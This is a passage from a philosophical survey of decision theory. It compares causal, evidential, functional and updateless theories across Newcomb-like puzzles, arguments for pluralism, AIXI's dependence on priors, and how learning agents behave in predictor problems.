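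Defenders of two-boxing say that taking one box is silly for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a follower of CDT would treat the two cases differently if offered a contract in advance. Before the prediction, a follower of CDT would sign a contract to take one box, because signing would make the million more likely, but wouldn't sign one to give up smoking, because that wouldn't affect whether they get cancer.

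According to the tickle defence of EDT, someone who notices their own urge to smoke already has the evidence that they are at higher risk of cancer. Smoking gives them no further evidence, so EDT lets them smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation to worry about. They recommend that philosophers drop the example.

They prefer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether it is true, and sends a letter only if exactly one of the following holds:

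- The house has no termites, and the owner will pay her $1,000 on reading the letter.
- The house has termites, and the owner will not pay.

Once the letter has arrived, paying means the house is sound and refusing means it isn't, so a follower of EDT pays. But people who would pay lose $1,000 whenever the letter reaches a sound house, and they have termites just as often as people who would refuse.

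In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of a referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that they dismiss EDT too quickly. Defenders of EDT such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued that medical cases like the smoking one would have to be very unusual for EDT to go wrong. The termite letter is harder to explain away, because the sender's honesty guarantees the correlation.

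### Death in Damascus and the psychopath button

CDT has trouble when choosing an option is evidence against that option. In one well-known story, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death predicts people's movements perfectly. The man can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values survival at $1,000,000.

If he expects to stay, he expects Death in Damascus, and CDT recommends fleeing to Aleppo. Once he expects to flee, he expects Death in Aleppo, and CDT recommends staying. The philosopher James Joyce proposes that the man settle where the two options look equally good. If s is the probability that he stays, staying is worth (1 − s) × $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth s × $1,000,000 − $1,000. They are equal at s = 0.5005, where each is worth $499,500.

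That figure is strange, because the man knows he will die wherever he goes. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem by offering him, for $1, a random coin that even Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide would give him a 50% chance of survival. But CDT also values the toss at $499,500, so if he follows CDT he won't pay the dollar. Followers of EDT and FDT would buy the coin, and if there were no coin they would stay at home and save the $1,000.

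Causal decision theorists have long accepted that the man's position is unstable, because whichever city he picks, he will have reason to think the other would have been better. They see this as a fact about his predicament rather than a fault in the theory. That is a fair account of his regret, but it doesn't explain why he should turn down the coin.

Andy Egan's psychopath button raises a similar problem without a perfect predictor. Pressing the button kills all psychopaths. You would like that, but not if you died too. You are fairly sure you aren't a psychopath, and certain that only a psychopath would press. Pressing doesn't make anyone a psychopath, and you probably aren't one now, so CDT seems to recommend pressing, even though doing so will almost certainly kill you.

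One defence of CDT is that you should keep revising your beliefs as you deliberate. As you become inclined to press, you should become more confident that you are a psychopath, which makes pressing look worse. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) defends CDT against cases of this kind. Ahmed (2010), a critic of CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either.

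### What being updateless adds

In a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take them to the city only if she believes they will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether they would. Being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, followers of CDT and EDT see nothing to gain from paying. They know this in advance, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind.

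| | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver is mistaken (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Someone who wouldn't pay | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

An updateless chooser compares these two rules and pays, even though they are already safe when they hand over the money.

A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if she expects the chooser to see it and still leave the $1,000 in the first. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes once the chooser sees the million. Before the prediction, though, followers of either theory would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they could. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that this would raise their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 without having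 to bind themselves.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

According to MacDermott and colleagues, any updateless theory leaves the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, whether it is evidential, causal or functional. Among updateless theories, accounting for logical links changes the choice only in the twin case, where updateless CDT defects. Among updateful theories, it also changes the choice in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where CDT takes both boxes and updateful FDT takes one. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for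 FDT, and it is easier to apply because it needs only correlations.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an agent shouldn't have to fear information. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes, because they would take only one box if they couldn't see the million, and the predictor would foresee this. An updateless chooser doesn't need the blindfold because they would take only one box even after seeing the million.

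In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she pays $10,000 to anyone who would have given her $100 on tails. If it lands tails, she asks for the $100. The coin has landed tails. Before the toss, a rule of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a rule of refusing has an expected value of zero, so an updateless chooser pays. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*.

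In his original post, *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov stipulates that the chooser first hears of the game after the toss, so they have had no chance to commit in advance. He wonders whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning. Unlike the hitchhiker, who has had the ride and may feel bound by a promise or by gratitude, the person who pays on tails gets nothing and has no favour to repay. Anyone who thinks that person should pay has to care about the rule itself, or about what would have happened had the coin landed heads.

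### The bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the best-known case against FDT. In it, you must take one of two open boxes. If you take Left, which contains a bomb, you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you, and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any future prediction.

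FDT recommends Left. Always taking Left saves $100 in all but one case in 10^24, so it does better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing about 10^26 dollars. MacAskill thinks a plausible theory should never recommend an option that is certain to be worse than another, and here the chooser knows exactly what will happen if they take each box.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result in a milder case. A blackmailer will cause $1,000,000 of damage unless her victim pays $1,000, but she makes the threat only if she predicts payment. If she wrongly predicts payment less than once in a thousand times, always refusing costs the victim less than $1,000 on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing even after the threat has arrived and the victim knows the blackmailer predicted wrongly.

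The bomb case is an objection to updatelessness specifically. By the definitions of MacDermott and colleagues, updateless versions of CDT and EDT would also take Left, while an updateful version of FDT would take account of the bomb and pay the $100. Someone could therefore keep the logical links and give up updatelessness, but a hitchhiker who followed the resulting theory would be left in the desert.

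MacAskill's other objections concern the logical links themselves. A predictor need not simulate anyone. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, she could go by nationality. Her predictions would then have nothing to do with the chooser's decision procedure, so FDT would presumably treat the correlation like the one in the smoking case and recommend taking both boxes. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders could accept this. MacAskill replies that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

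It may also be unclear whether two systems are running the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. It is computing something different if the sign means the same thing there as here, but it is computing the same thing in another notation if the sign marks positive numbers there. He doubts that any further fact settles which it is, and if none does, no fact settles what FDT recommends either.

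Reasoning about what would happen if a procedure gave a different output is also technically difficult. Its output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so imagining a different one means imagining that a mathematical truth is false. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including that the opaque box contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for such reasoning, and say that working out what depends on what is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They note that people seem to reason this way informally, as mathematicians do with conjectures that may be false.

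### "Why aren't you rich?"

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. By the time anyone chooses, the opaque box is already full for most one-boxers and empty for most two-boxers. In either case, a person gets $1,000 more by also taking the transparent box.

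Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems are unfair. A predictor could reward people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, and that wouldn't be a reason to choose alphabetically. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the chooser does, or would do, in that problem. They say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

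They also deny that the extra $1,000 is neutral evidence for CDT. Taking both boxes looks better in every case only if we hold the prediction fixed while varying the act, which is how CDT evaluates options. If we vary the prediction along with the act, taking both looks worse.

Schwarz's main objection is that the comparison mixes up two questions. The first is who does better in a given situation, and the answer is people who follow CDT. Someone who can see a million in the second box gets more by taking both boxes, and a blackmail victim who can avoid ruin for $1 does much better by paying. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but this victim already has been, and Schwarz says not being blackmailed is "not something you can choose." The second question also counts which situations people end up in, and there FDT looks better. An engineer deciding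 what kind of agent to build would care about the second question, but an agent built with a good disposition can still act badly in a particular case because of it.

A commenter on Schwarz's post answered that the situations where FDT does worse can't arise if the predictor is perfect, because a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never threaten someone who was going to refuse. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. He granted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he thought it fairer to compare the theories over a wide range of problems, however those problems arose. He said he couldn't prove that his test was better.

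Even an engineer might not choose FDT. Schwarz suggests building an agent that follows CDT but has different preferences. An agent that cares about its twin as much as itself will cooperate, and one that is too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse to pay. This wouldn't help in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours. MacDermott and colleagues expect such problems to be common for AI systems, because others can copy or inspect a system's code.

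Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to do badly even when judged as a disposition. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none, so FDT recommends having children. Followers of CDT in his position don't have children and live happier lives. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the problem is unfair because the outcome depends on the father's choice as well as the son's. But a causal decision theorist can make a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, where the outcome depends on a box that the chooser doesn't control.

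Causal decision theory also has trouble with the idea that people shouldn't pass up a sure gain. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a case of Ahmed's in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the box, the chooser must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that the predictor was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

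Because the predictor is very reliable, a follower of CDT bets that she was right. But whether they took one box or both, they would have been $50 better off making the opposite choice and the opposite bet, whatever she predicted. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theorists can't appeal to the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem if following their own theory means passing up a sure $50 here.

Schwarz replies that people control only their present choice and should treat their later choices as they would another person's. This reply keeps CDT consistent, but like Gustafsson's money pumps, it relies on the assumption that earlier plans don't constrain later choices. Someone who thinks people can rationally stick to a plan will find neither argument convincing.

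### Measuring what a theory earns

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers keep claiming that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes scoring a theory by the average utility people would have if a policy-maker got a whole population to follow it, perhaps through education.

In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how the predictor works. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the chance that she predicts two-boxing. Followers of CDT take the extra $1,000 but lose the million more often, so on average:

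CDT's score − EDT's score = $1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ

CDT therefore does better when Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor relies on age, sex and education, teaching people a new decision theory won't change her predictions, so Δ is zero and CDT yields $1,000 more than EDT. If she can detect which theory people follow, Δ may be close to 1, in which case EDT yields almost $1,000,000 more than CDT.

This helps explain why people still argue despite the 99% figure. The figure measures how often the predictor has been right, not whether she would still be right if people changed how they decide. A predictor who bases her predictions on nationality could have an excellent record and still miss that change completely.

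Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, under which people choose what would be best for them individually, rather than what is best on average for the population. If smoking makes most people better off but some worse off, and everyone knows which group they belong to, this theory does better than advice based on the average. He proves that it is optimal by his measure if people's beliefs are correct and the theory they follow affects them only through their acts. The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor responds to the theory itself. Personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes there, and it scores the same as CDT if the predictor treats followers of the two theories alike.

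The measure defines "doing better" precisely, but it doesn't answer Schwarz, because it scores the adoption of a theory rather than a single act. Someone who sees that both transparent boxes are full can accept all of Sjölander's results and still wonder why they should leave $1,000 behind.

### What judgements about cases can settle

Cases are useful for exposing inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, although the payoffs have the same structure. Those people need to change one of their answers or identify a difference that matters, such as the promise to the driver. Cases can also show that a problem omits a detail the answer depends on. Sjölander, for example, distinguishes a predictor's record from the predictor's response to a change of theory.

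These cases are much less useful for choosing between theories whose defenders accept the consequences. Soares and Levinstein (2017) say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that CDT and EDT both face fatal counterexamples. Schwarz answers that he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict, and he suspects that Ahmed would say the same of EDT. He admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement about blackmail right from neutral premises. Counting how many people or language models take one box wouldn't settle the matter either.

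The question underlying most of these disagreements is whether to judge an act by what it achieves now or by the rule it belongs to. The bomb case makes the first view attractive and the hitchhiker case the second, and another case of the same kind seems unlikely to settle the question. Some philosophers conclude that no single theory is correct.

CDT, EDT and FDT are all rules for maximising expected utility and differ only in how to calculate it, so the dispute between them damages the larger argument about AI less than it may seem. A machine following any of them would be an agent in the decision-theoretic sense, but we would need to know which one it followed to predict how it would treat a copy of itself.

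## Arguments that no single decision theory is ideal

Experts still disagree about Newcomb's problem half a century after Nozick published it. In 2020, PhilPapers asked academic philosophers around the world about it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31% favoured one box, and the rest gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough.

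Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Amateurs seem to lean the other way. When Scientific American asked its readers in the 1970s, 483 of the 652 who replied said they would take one box. According to a review of the book *Newcomb's Problem*, Nozick had already found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was.

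This is weak evidence that the question has no answer. In the same survey, 67% of philosophers favoured atheism and 19% theism, and hardly anyone would infer from this that there is no fact about whether God exists. The specialists' majority also doesn't do much to show that two-boxing is right, because there were only 48 specialists, they chose their field, and many of them learned it from one another. To show that no single decision theory is correct, we need an argument from decision theory itself.

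### Choosing as an election

In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), the philosopher Briggs argues that no single decision theory is ideal. EDT, CDT and Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory each seem right in some cases and wrong in others. Briggs thinks this is no accident, and explains it by treating a decision as an election in which the voters are the chooser's possible future selves.

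There is one future self for each option. They want the same things but have different evidence, because each knows which option they took. In Newcomb's problem, the self who took one box thinks the opaque box was full, and the self who took both thinks it was empty. Both think taking two boxes would have paid $1,000 more than taking one, so they vote unanimously for two boxes.

We can write both of the main theories as voting rules. Let V(X, c) be the value of option X according to the self who chose c, if we hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't cause. Then:

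CDT's score for X = Σ P(c) × V(X, c)

EDT's score for X = V(X, X)

The sum runs over all the options c, and P(c) is the chooser's present probability of choosing c. CDT therefore values X by averaging the values that all the future selves assign to it, weighted by how likely each self is to exist, whereas EDT uses only the value assigned by the self who chose X.

Briggs proposes two conditions on a decision theory and proves that no theory can meet both. Under the Pareto condition, a theory should prefer X to Y if every future self does. Self-sovereignty protects a future self's authority over the option it chose. EDT violates the Pareto condition in Newcomb's problem, where it goes against the unanimous preference of the future selves, so an evidentialist has to drop that condition. CDT can't violate it, because CDT averages the future selves' preferences, and an average of preferences that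 all favour X also favours X. By Briggs's theorem, a causal decision theorist must therefore give up self-sovereignty.

A three-box example shows how the selves can disagree the way voters do. Suppose a reliable predictor puts nothing in the box she expects you to take, $10 in the next box and $5 in the one after that, where the order is A, B, C and then A again.

| | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
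| She predicted A | $0 | $10 | $5 |
| She predicted B | $5 | $0 | $10 |
| She predicted C | $10 | $5 | $0 |

The self who took A expects that the predictor predicted A, and so ranks the boxes B, C, A. The self who took B ranks them C, A, B, and the self who took C ranks them A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the same cycle as in the earlier company board example, except that the rankings come from three selves of one person instead of three directors.

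Future selves can report how strongly they prefer one option to another, because their preferences come with utilities, and voting paradoxes often go away when voters can do this. This doesn't answer Briggs's argument, though, because its conditions apply to the final ranking, which a theory that uses strength of preference still has to produce. A better reply is that future selves shouldn't have votes at all. A follower of CDT can say that only the present self is deciding, and that self doesn't yet have the evidence that the choice will provide.

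Even if the theorem rules out a perfect theory, some theories may still be better than others, just as some voting systems may be better than others despite Arrow's theorem. Briggs also thinks that most real decisions resemble elections in which all the voters agree, and in those cases every plausible theory leads to the same choice.

### Two kinds of pluralism

Bales goes further in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, arguing that it is indeterminate what "rationally permissible" means and that CDT and EDT are two ways of making it precise. The word "tall" is indeterminate in a similar way. Someone who is 190 cm is tall by any sensible standard, but there may be no fact about whether someone who is 178 cm is tall until we choose a cut-off. On this view, an option that both theories permit is permissible however we make the term precise, but in Newcomb's problem, where they disagree, neither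 answer is determinately right.

This explains why clever people keep disagreeing without anyone making a mistake. It is less helpful to someone facing Newcomb's problem, who still has to decide whether to take one box or both. It also doesn't explain why we should make the notion precise in only these two ways, since FDT and benchmark theory have defenders too.

Jack Spencer's pluralism is different, because he thinks every decision problem has a determinate answer. In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (2019), Spencer calls a theory monist if the same quantity, such as causal expected utility, makes options rational in every problem. He thinks different quantities do this in different problems.

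One of Spencer's reasons is a case in which a reliable predictor, the Frustrater, divides $100 between two opaque boxes. If she expects you to take one of the boxes, she puts all the money in the other. If she expects you to take an envelope containing $40 instead, she puts $50 in each box. You can't randomise. Whatever you believe about her prediction, the expected contents of the two boxes add up to $100, so CDT values at least one box at $50 or more and never recommends the envelope. But anyone who takes a box should expect to find it empty. Spencer concludes that you should take the $40.

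He also has a more general argument, which starts from a case involving a predictor. There is $100 in either a white box or a black box, and you choose one by pointing to it with either hand. Pointing with your right hand earns an extra $5. The predictor tries to put the money in the box you won't choose, but she predicts your choice with 90% accuracy if you point with your right hand and only 50% accuracy if you point with your left.

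| | $100 in the white box | $100 in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Right hand, white | $105 | $5 |
| Left hand, white | $100 | $0 |
| Right hand, black | $5 | $105 |
| Left hand, black | $0 | $100 |

Wherever the money is, you get $5 more by pointing to a given box with your right hand than with your left. But people who use their right hand win $15 on average (0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5), while people who use their left hand win $50. Spencer thinks you should use your left hand.

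Now suppose you can point only to the white box, and using your right hand still gets you $5 more whatever the predictor did. This is a Newcomb problem, and Spencer, who favours taking two boxes, thinks you should now use your right hand. So removing the option of pointing to the black box reverses his ranking of the two ways of pointing to the white one.

Ordinary quantities don't behave like this. If Ann is taller than Ben, she is still taller after Carol leaves the room. Causal and evidential expected utility are like height in this respect, because how two options compare doesn't depend on what else is available. If Spencer's verdicts are right, neither is a complete account of rational choice. He adds that the theorems behind expected utility, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, all imply that a permissible option stays permissible when we remove some of the others. He therefore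 thinks at least one of their axioms isn't a requirement of rationality.

His own theory uses a series of quantities with CDT at one end and EDT at the other. CDT holds fixed the whole past up to the moment of choice. The next quantity holds fixed a slightly shorter stretch of the past, and so on, until EDT holds nothing fixed. The rule is to start with CDT and move along the series only until some option is stable, meaning that it would still look best once you knew you were going to choose it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is stable under CDT, so you take both. In the Frustrater's game, neither box is stable while you hold her prediction fixed. You have to move to a quantity that holds fixed only what happened before she predicted, and this favours the envelope.

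Spencer supports the ordering with a simulation of 15,000 random decision problems. He scored each of five quantities by the average causal expected utility of the option it favoured. With CDT's average set at 1, three others scored 0.978, 0.969 and 0.965, and EDT scored 0.964. I don't think this should persuade an evidentialist, because CDT can't lose when options are scored by causal expected utility.

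### The monist's reply

The simplest reply is to accept the strange verdicts. A causal decision theorist can insist that one of the Frustrater's boxes is the better choice, and an evidentialist can keep taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The argument from pointing hands doesn't work against someone who rejects either of its two verdicts.

A monist who shares Spencer's intuitions can look for a quantity that does depend on which options are available. One candidate puts options that are stable under CDT ahead of all the others, and then ranks by EDT within each group. It gives the verdicts Spencer wants in all the cases so far, but he has a counterexample with three shells:

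| | Shell A | Shell B | Shell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| She predicted A | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| She predicted B | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| She predicted C | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only A is stable, since anyone who takes B wishes they had taken C, and vice versa. The candidate theory therefore always recommends A. But someone who doubts that they will take A should expect $9 or $10 in each of the other shells, and Spencer thinks it would be irrational for them to take A. He also uses this case to reject Briggs's self-sovereignty condition, and the case of the pointing hands to reject the Pareto condition. Briggs's theorem is not a problem for someone who rejects both conditions.

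However, counterexamples can't refute monism in general. Suppose we knew the right answers to every decision problem. We could define a quantity that equals 1 for each permissible option and 0 for every other, and maximising it would always give the right answer. Spencer admits this, but objects that such a quantity explains nothing, because nobody could say why maximising it should matter.

A monist can also point out that Spencer's theory is itself a single procedure. Everyone who follows it starts at the same end of the same series and stops at the first stable option. A programmer could, in principle, write it as one program. If an ideal decision theory is a rule that gives the correct choice for every chooser and every problem, then Spencer thinks there is one, and disagrees with monists only about why its answers are correct. Bales's view more seriously threatens the first step of the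 argument about AI because, if he is right, there is sometimes no correct answer for an advanced machine to converge on.

### Hedging between theories

Someone who doesn't know which decision theory is right still has to decide how to act. They could follow the theory they think is most likely right, but they could also consider how much is at stake according to each.

Suppose you give EDT a probability of c and CDT the rest, and that the transparent box in Newcomb's problem contains T dollars. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by T. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, taking one box is better under EDT by $980,000 − T. Weighting each difference by the probability of the theory behind it, you should take one box when:

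c × ($980,000 − T) > (1 − c) × T, which simplifies to c > T / $980,000

With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, you should take one box if you give EDT a probability of more than about 0.1%. With $490,000 in it, you should do so only if you think EDT is more likely than not. Many people's confidence in one-boxing does tend to fall as the amount in the transparent box grows, and neither theory on its own explains this gradual change.

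In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, William MacAskill and colleagues argue that hedging between EDT and CDT usually favours EDT if the chooser cares about everyone and the universe is large. A large universe probably contains many people who think like you and face similar choices. Your choice is evidence about theirs, so EDT counts what all of them will do, while CDT counts only what you cause. If a thousand altruists with perfectly correlated choices face Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more under CDT, but taking one box is worth $979 million more under EDT. A chooser who hedges should then take one box even if they think EDT has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

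I find this hard to accept for the same reason many people reject Pascal's wager. A theory shouldn't win just because its stakes are enormous, and someone could invent a theory with higher stakes than EDT's. The calculation also assumes that a dollar under CDT counts the same as a dollar under EDT. Neither theory requires this, though it seems natural when both use the same utility function.

Hedging between decision theories also leads to a regress, because a rule for hedging is itself a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and people can doubt that rule too. So hedging doesn't let a pluralist avoid the question of which rule is right, and a monist might even propose the hedging rule as the ideal theory.

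### What to believe and what to build

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Academic philosophers mostly want a criterion, meaning the true standard of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have more often written about the algorithm a machine should run. People who accept CDT as the criterion often don't want anyone to build a machine that follows it. CDT itself recommends building a machine that takes one box if a predictor will inspect the machine, just as it recommends signing a one-boxing contract before the prediction.

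The agreement has limits. Suppose a follower of CDT finishes programming a machine at noon. One predictor will read the machine's code at one o'clock and base her prediction on it, so the programmer makes the machine take one box when it meets her. Another predictor made her forecast at eleven, from what she knew about the programmer. Nothing the programmer does at noon can change that forecast, so the programmer makes the machine take both boxes when it meets her. The machine therefore treats equally accurate predictors differently depending on whether they made their predictions before or after noon.

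Defenders of FDT think this counts against CDT as a criterion too, because CDT doesn't endorse its own use and the design it does endorse contains an arbitrary date. They say it would be simpler to adopt an updateless theory from the start. A causal decision theorist can answer that the true criterion needn't be the best procedure, and that the bomb case is a worse problem for updateless theories.

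Someone might also deny that there is a true criterion. Decision theories would then be tools, better or worse for some purpose. Engineers would still have to choose one, but looking for the ideal one would make no more sense than looking for the ideal vehicle.

Those engineers would also face problems with updateless theories. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai, who originally proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), lists problems that remained unsolved when Dai largely stopped working on the subject. Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track, and suggests that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as a source of new puzzles rather than an advance.

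One of the puzzles turns "Why aren't you rich?" against UDT. In a population where 99% follow UDT and 1% follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which, random pairs play the twins' prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. The followers of UDT cooperate, because they all choose alike and most of the people they meet also follow UDT. They earn 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. The followers of CDT defect, and earn an average of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. A defender of UDT can reply that in a population made up entirely of CDT followers, each would earn only $1,000. Still, anyone who judges theories by how rich their followers get has to decide whether to compare followers within a mixed population or between populations that each follow a single theory.

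Selfishness causes a different problem. Suppose a machine cares about its own future and expects someone to copy it. Before the copying, it wants the two copies to share whatever they get, because it might turn out to be either of them, but afterwards each copy wants everything for itself. UDT avoids this conflict only by assuming that the chooser doesn't care which copy it is, and people do seem to care about such things.

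Dai also lists commitment races. When two updateless machines bargain, each may gain by committing to a high demand before it works out what the other will do, since the other then has to give way. If both reason this way, both commit early and get nothing. UDT assumes that a chooser can read its own program and work out mathematically which other choosers it resembles. People can't do this, so it is also unclear how UDT applies to them.

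### AIXI and the choice of a starting point

Computer scientists have tried to define an ideal chooser mathematically. The best-known attempt is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed around 2000. AIXI receives observations and rewards from an unknown world, and tries to get as much reward as possible. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One way to write the score of a policy π is:

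Score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(w)) × V(π, w)

The sum runs over all computable worlds w. K(w) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates w, and V(π, w) is the expected total reward from following policy π in w. AIXI follows the policy with the highest score. No real computer could run it, because no program can compute K(w) for every w. The hope was that AIXI would still serve as a standard for measuring real machines.

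The length of a program depends on the programming language. This matters less over time for prediction, because a predictor sees the same data whatever it expected, and enough data can correct a bad starting point. But an agent that chooses actions sees only the results of the actions it tries. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter use this difference to show how badly AIXI can do.

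For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a programming language in which the shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then starts out assigning nearly all its probability to such worlds. As long as doing nothing brings in a little reward, it keeps doing nothing and never learns that the danger was imaginary.

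They also show that one of the main claims for AIXI's optimality doesn't set it apart from any other policy. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in some. But when we allow all computable worlds, every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy some world rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes anything else. AIXI does maximise the score above, but the score depends on the language chosen, and in another language the same behaviour may score close to the minimum.

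The result shows that maximising expected reward isn't enough to define an ideal chooser, because two machines that follow this rule perfectly can behave in completely different ways for ever if they start with different beliefs. It doesn't affect the rule itself once the starting beliefs are given. Someone who wants a unique ideal also has to say which starting beliefs are correct, and Leike and Hutter found no neutral way to choose the language that determines them.

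### Choosers that are part of the world

AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. It sends out actions and receives observations, but nothing in the world can alter its computation. A real AI runs on a computer that other people can copy, switch off or destroy. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that this difference undermines much of the standard theory of rational choice. AIXI can't represent its own situation correctly, because it considers only computable worlds and a world containing AIXI isn't computable.

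A smaller machine has the same trouble, because it can't hold a complete model of a world that contains itself and other systems as complicated as it is. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the strongest guarantees for learning by Bayes' rule require the learner's hypotheses to include the true world, or something close enough to it. Otherwise, the learner can grow more and more confident in a false hypothesis.

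The trouble gets worse when the world responds to how the machine makes decisions. Aryal and colleagues describe a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues about reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. Many such machines estimate each action's value from experience and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb-like worlds, these machines can settle only on ratifiable policies, those whose actions look best to someone already following them. They may never settle on the policy that earns the most.

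We can see why with the small version of Newcomb's problem that Aryal and colleagues use, in which the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. Suppose the machine's policy is to take only the opaque box with probability p, and a perfect predictor reads this policy and fills the opaque box with the same probability. Taking one box then earns an average of 10p dollars a round, and taking both earns 10p + 1. Taking both looks $1 better whatever p is, so the machine does it more often. As p falls, the predictor fills the opaque box less often. The machine ends up with $1 a round, when it could have had $10 by always taking one box.

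So a machine can learn to act as CDT recommends without anyone programming it to. Training may therefore not push AI towards the ideal theory, since here it leads to a policy that earns a tenth of what the machine could get. A different training method, such as one that compares the earnings of whole policies, might do better. The theory a machine ends up following may depend as much on how it is trained as on which theory is best.

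Aryal and colleagues built a machine that does compare whole policies, using a theory of choice called infra-Bayesianism. When there are grounds for assigning a probability, the machine takes an average as usual. When there are none, it keeps a set of possibilities and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across them. In the small Newcomb problem, the machine took one box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy.

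This result is less impressive than it sounds. Aryal and colleagues gave the machine the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and worst-case reasoning played no part. Any system that compares policies using a correct model of the predictor would do the same, and an agent following EDT would also take one box.

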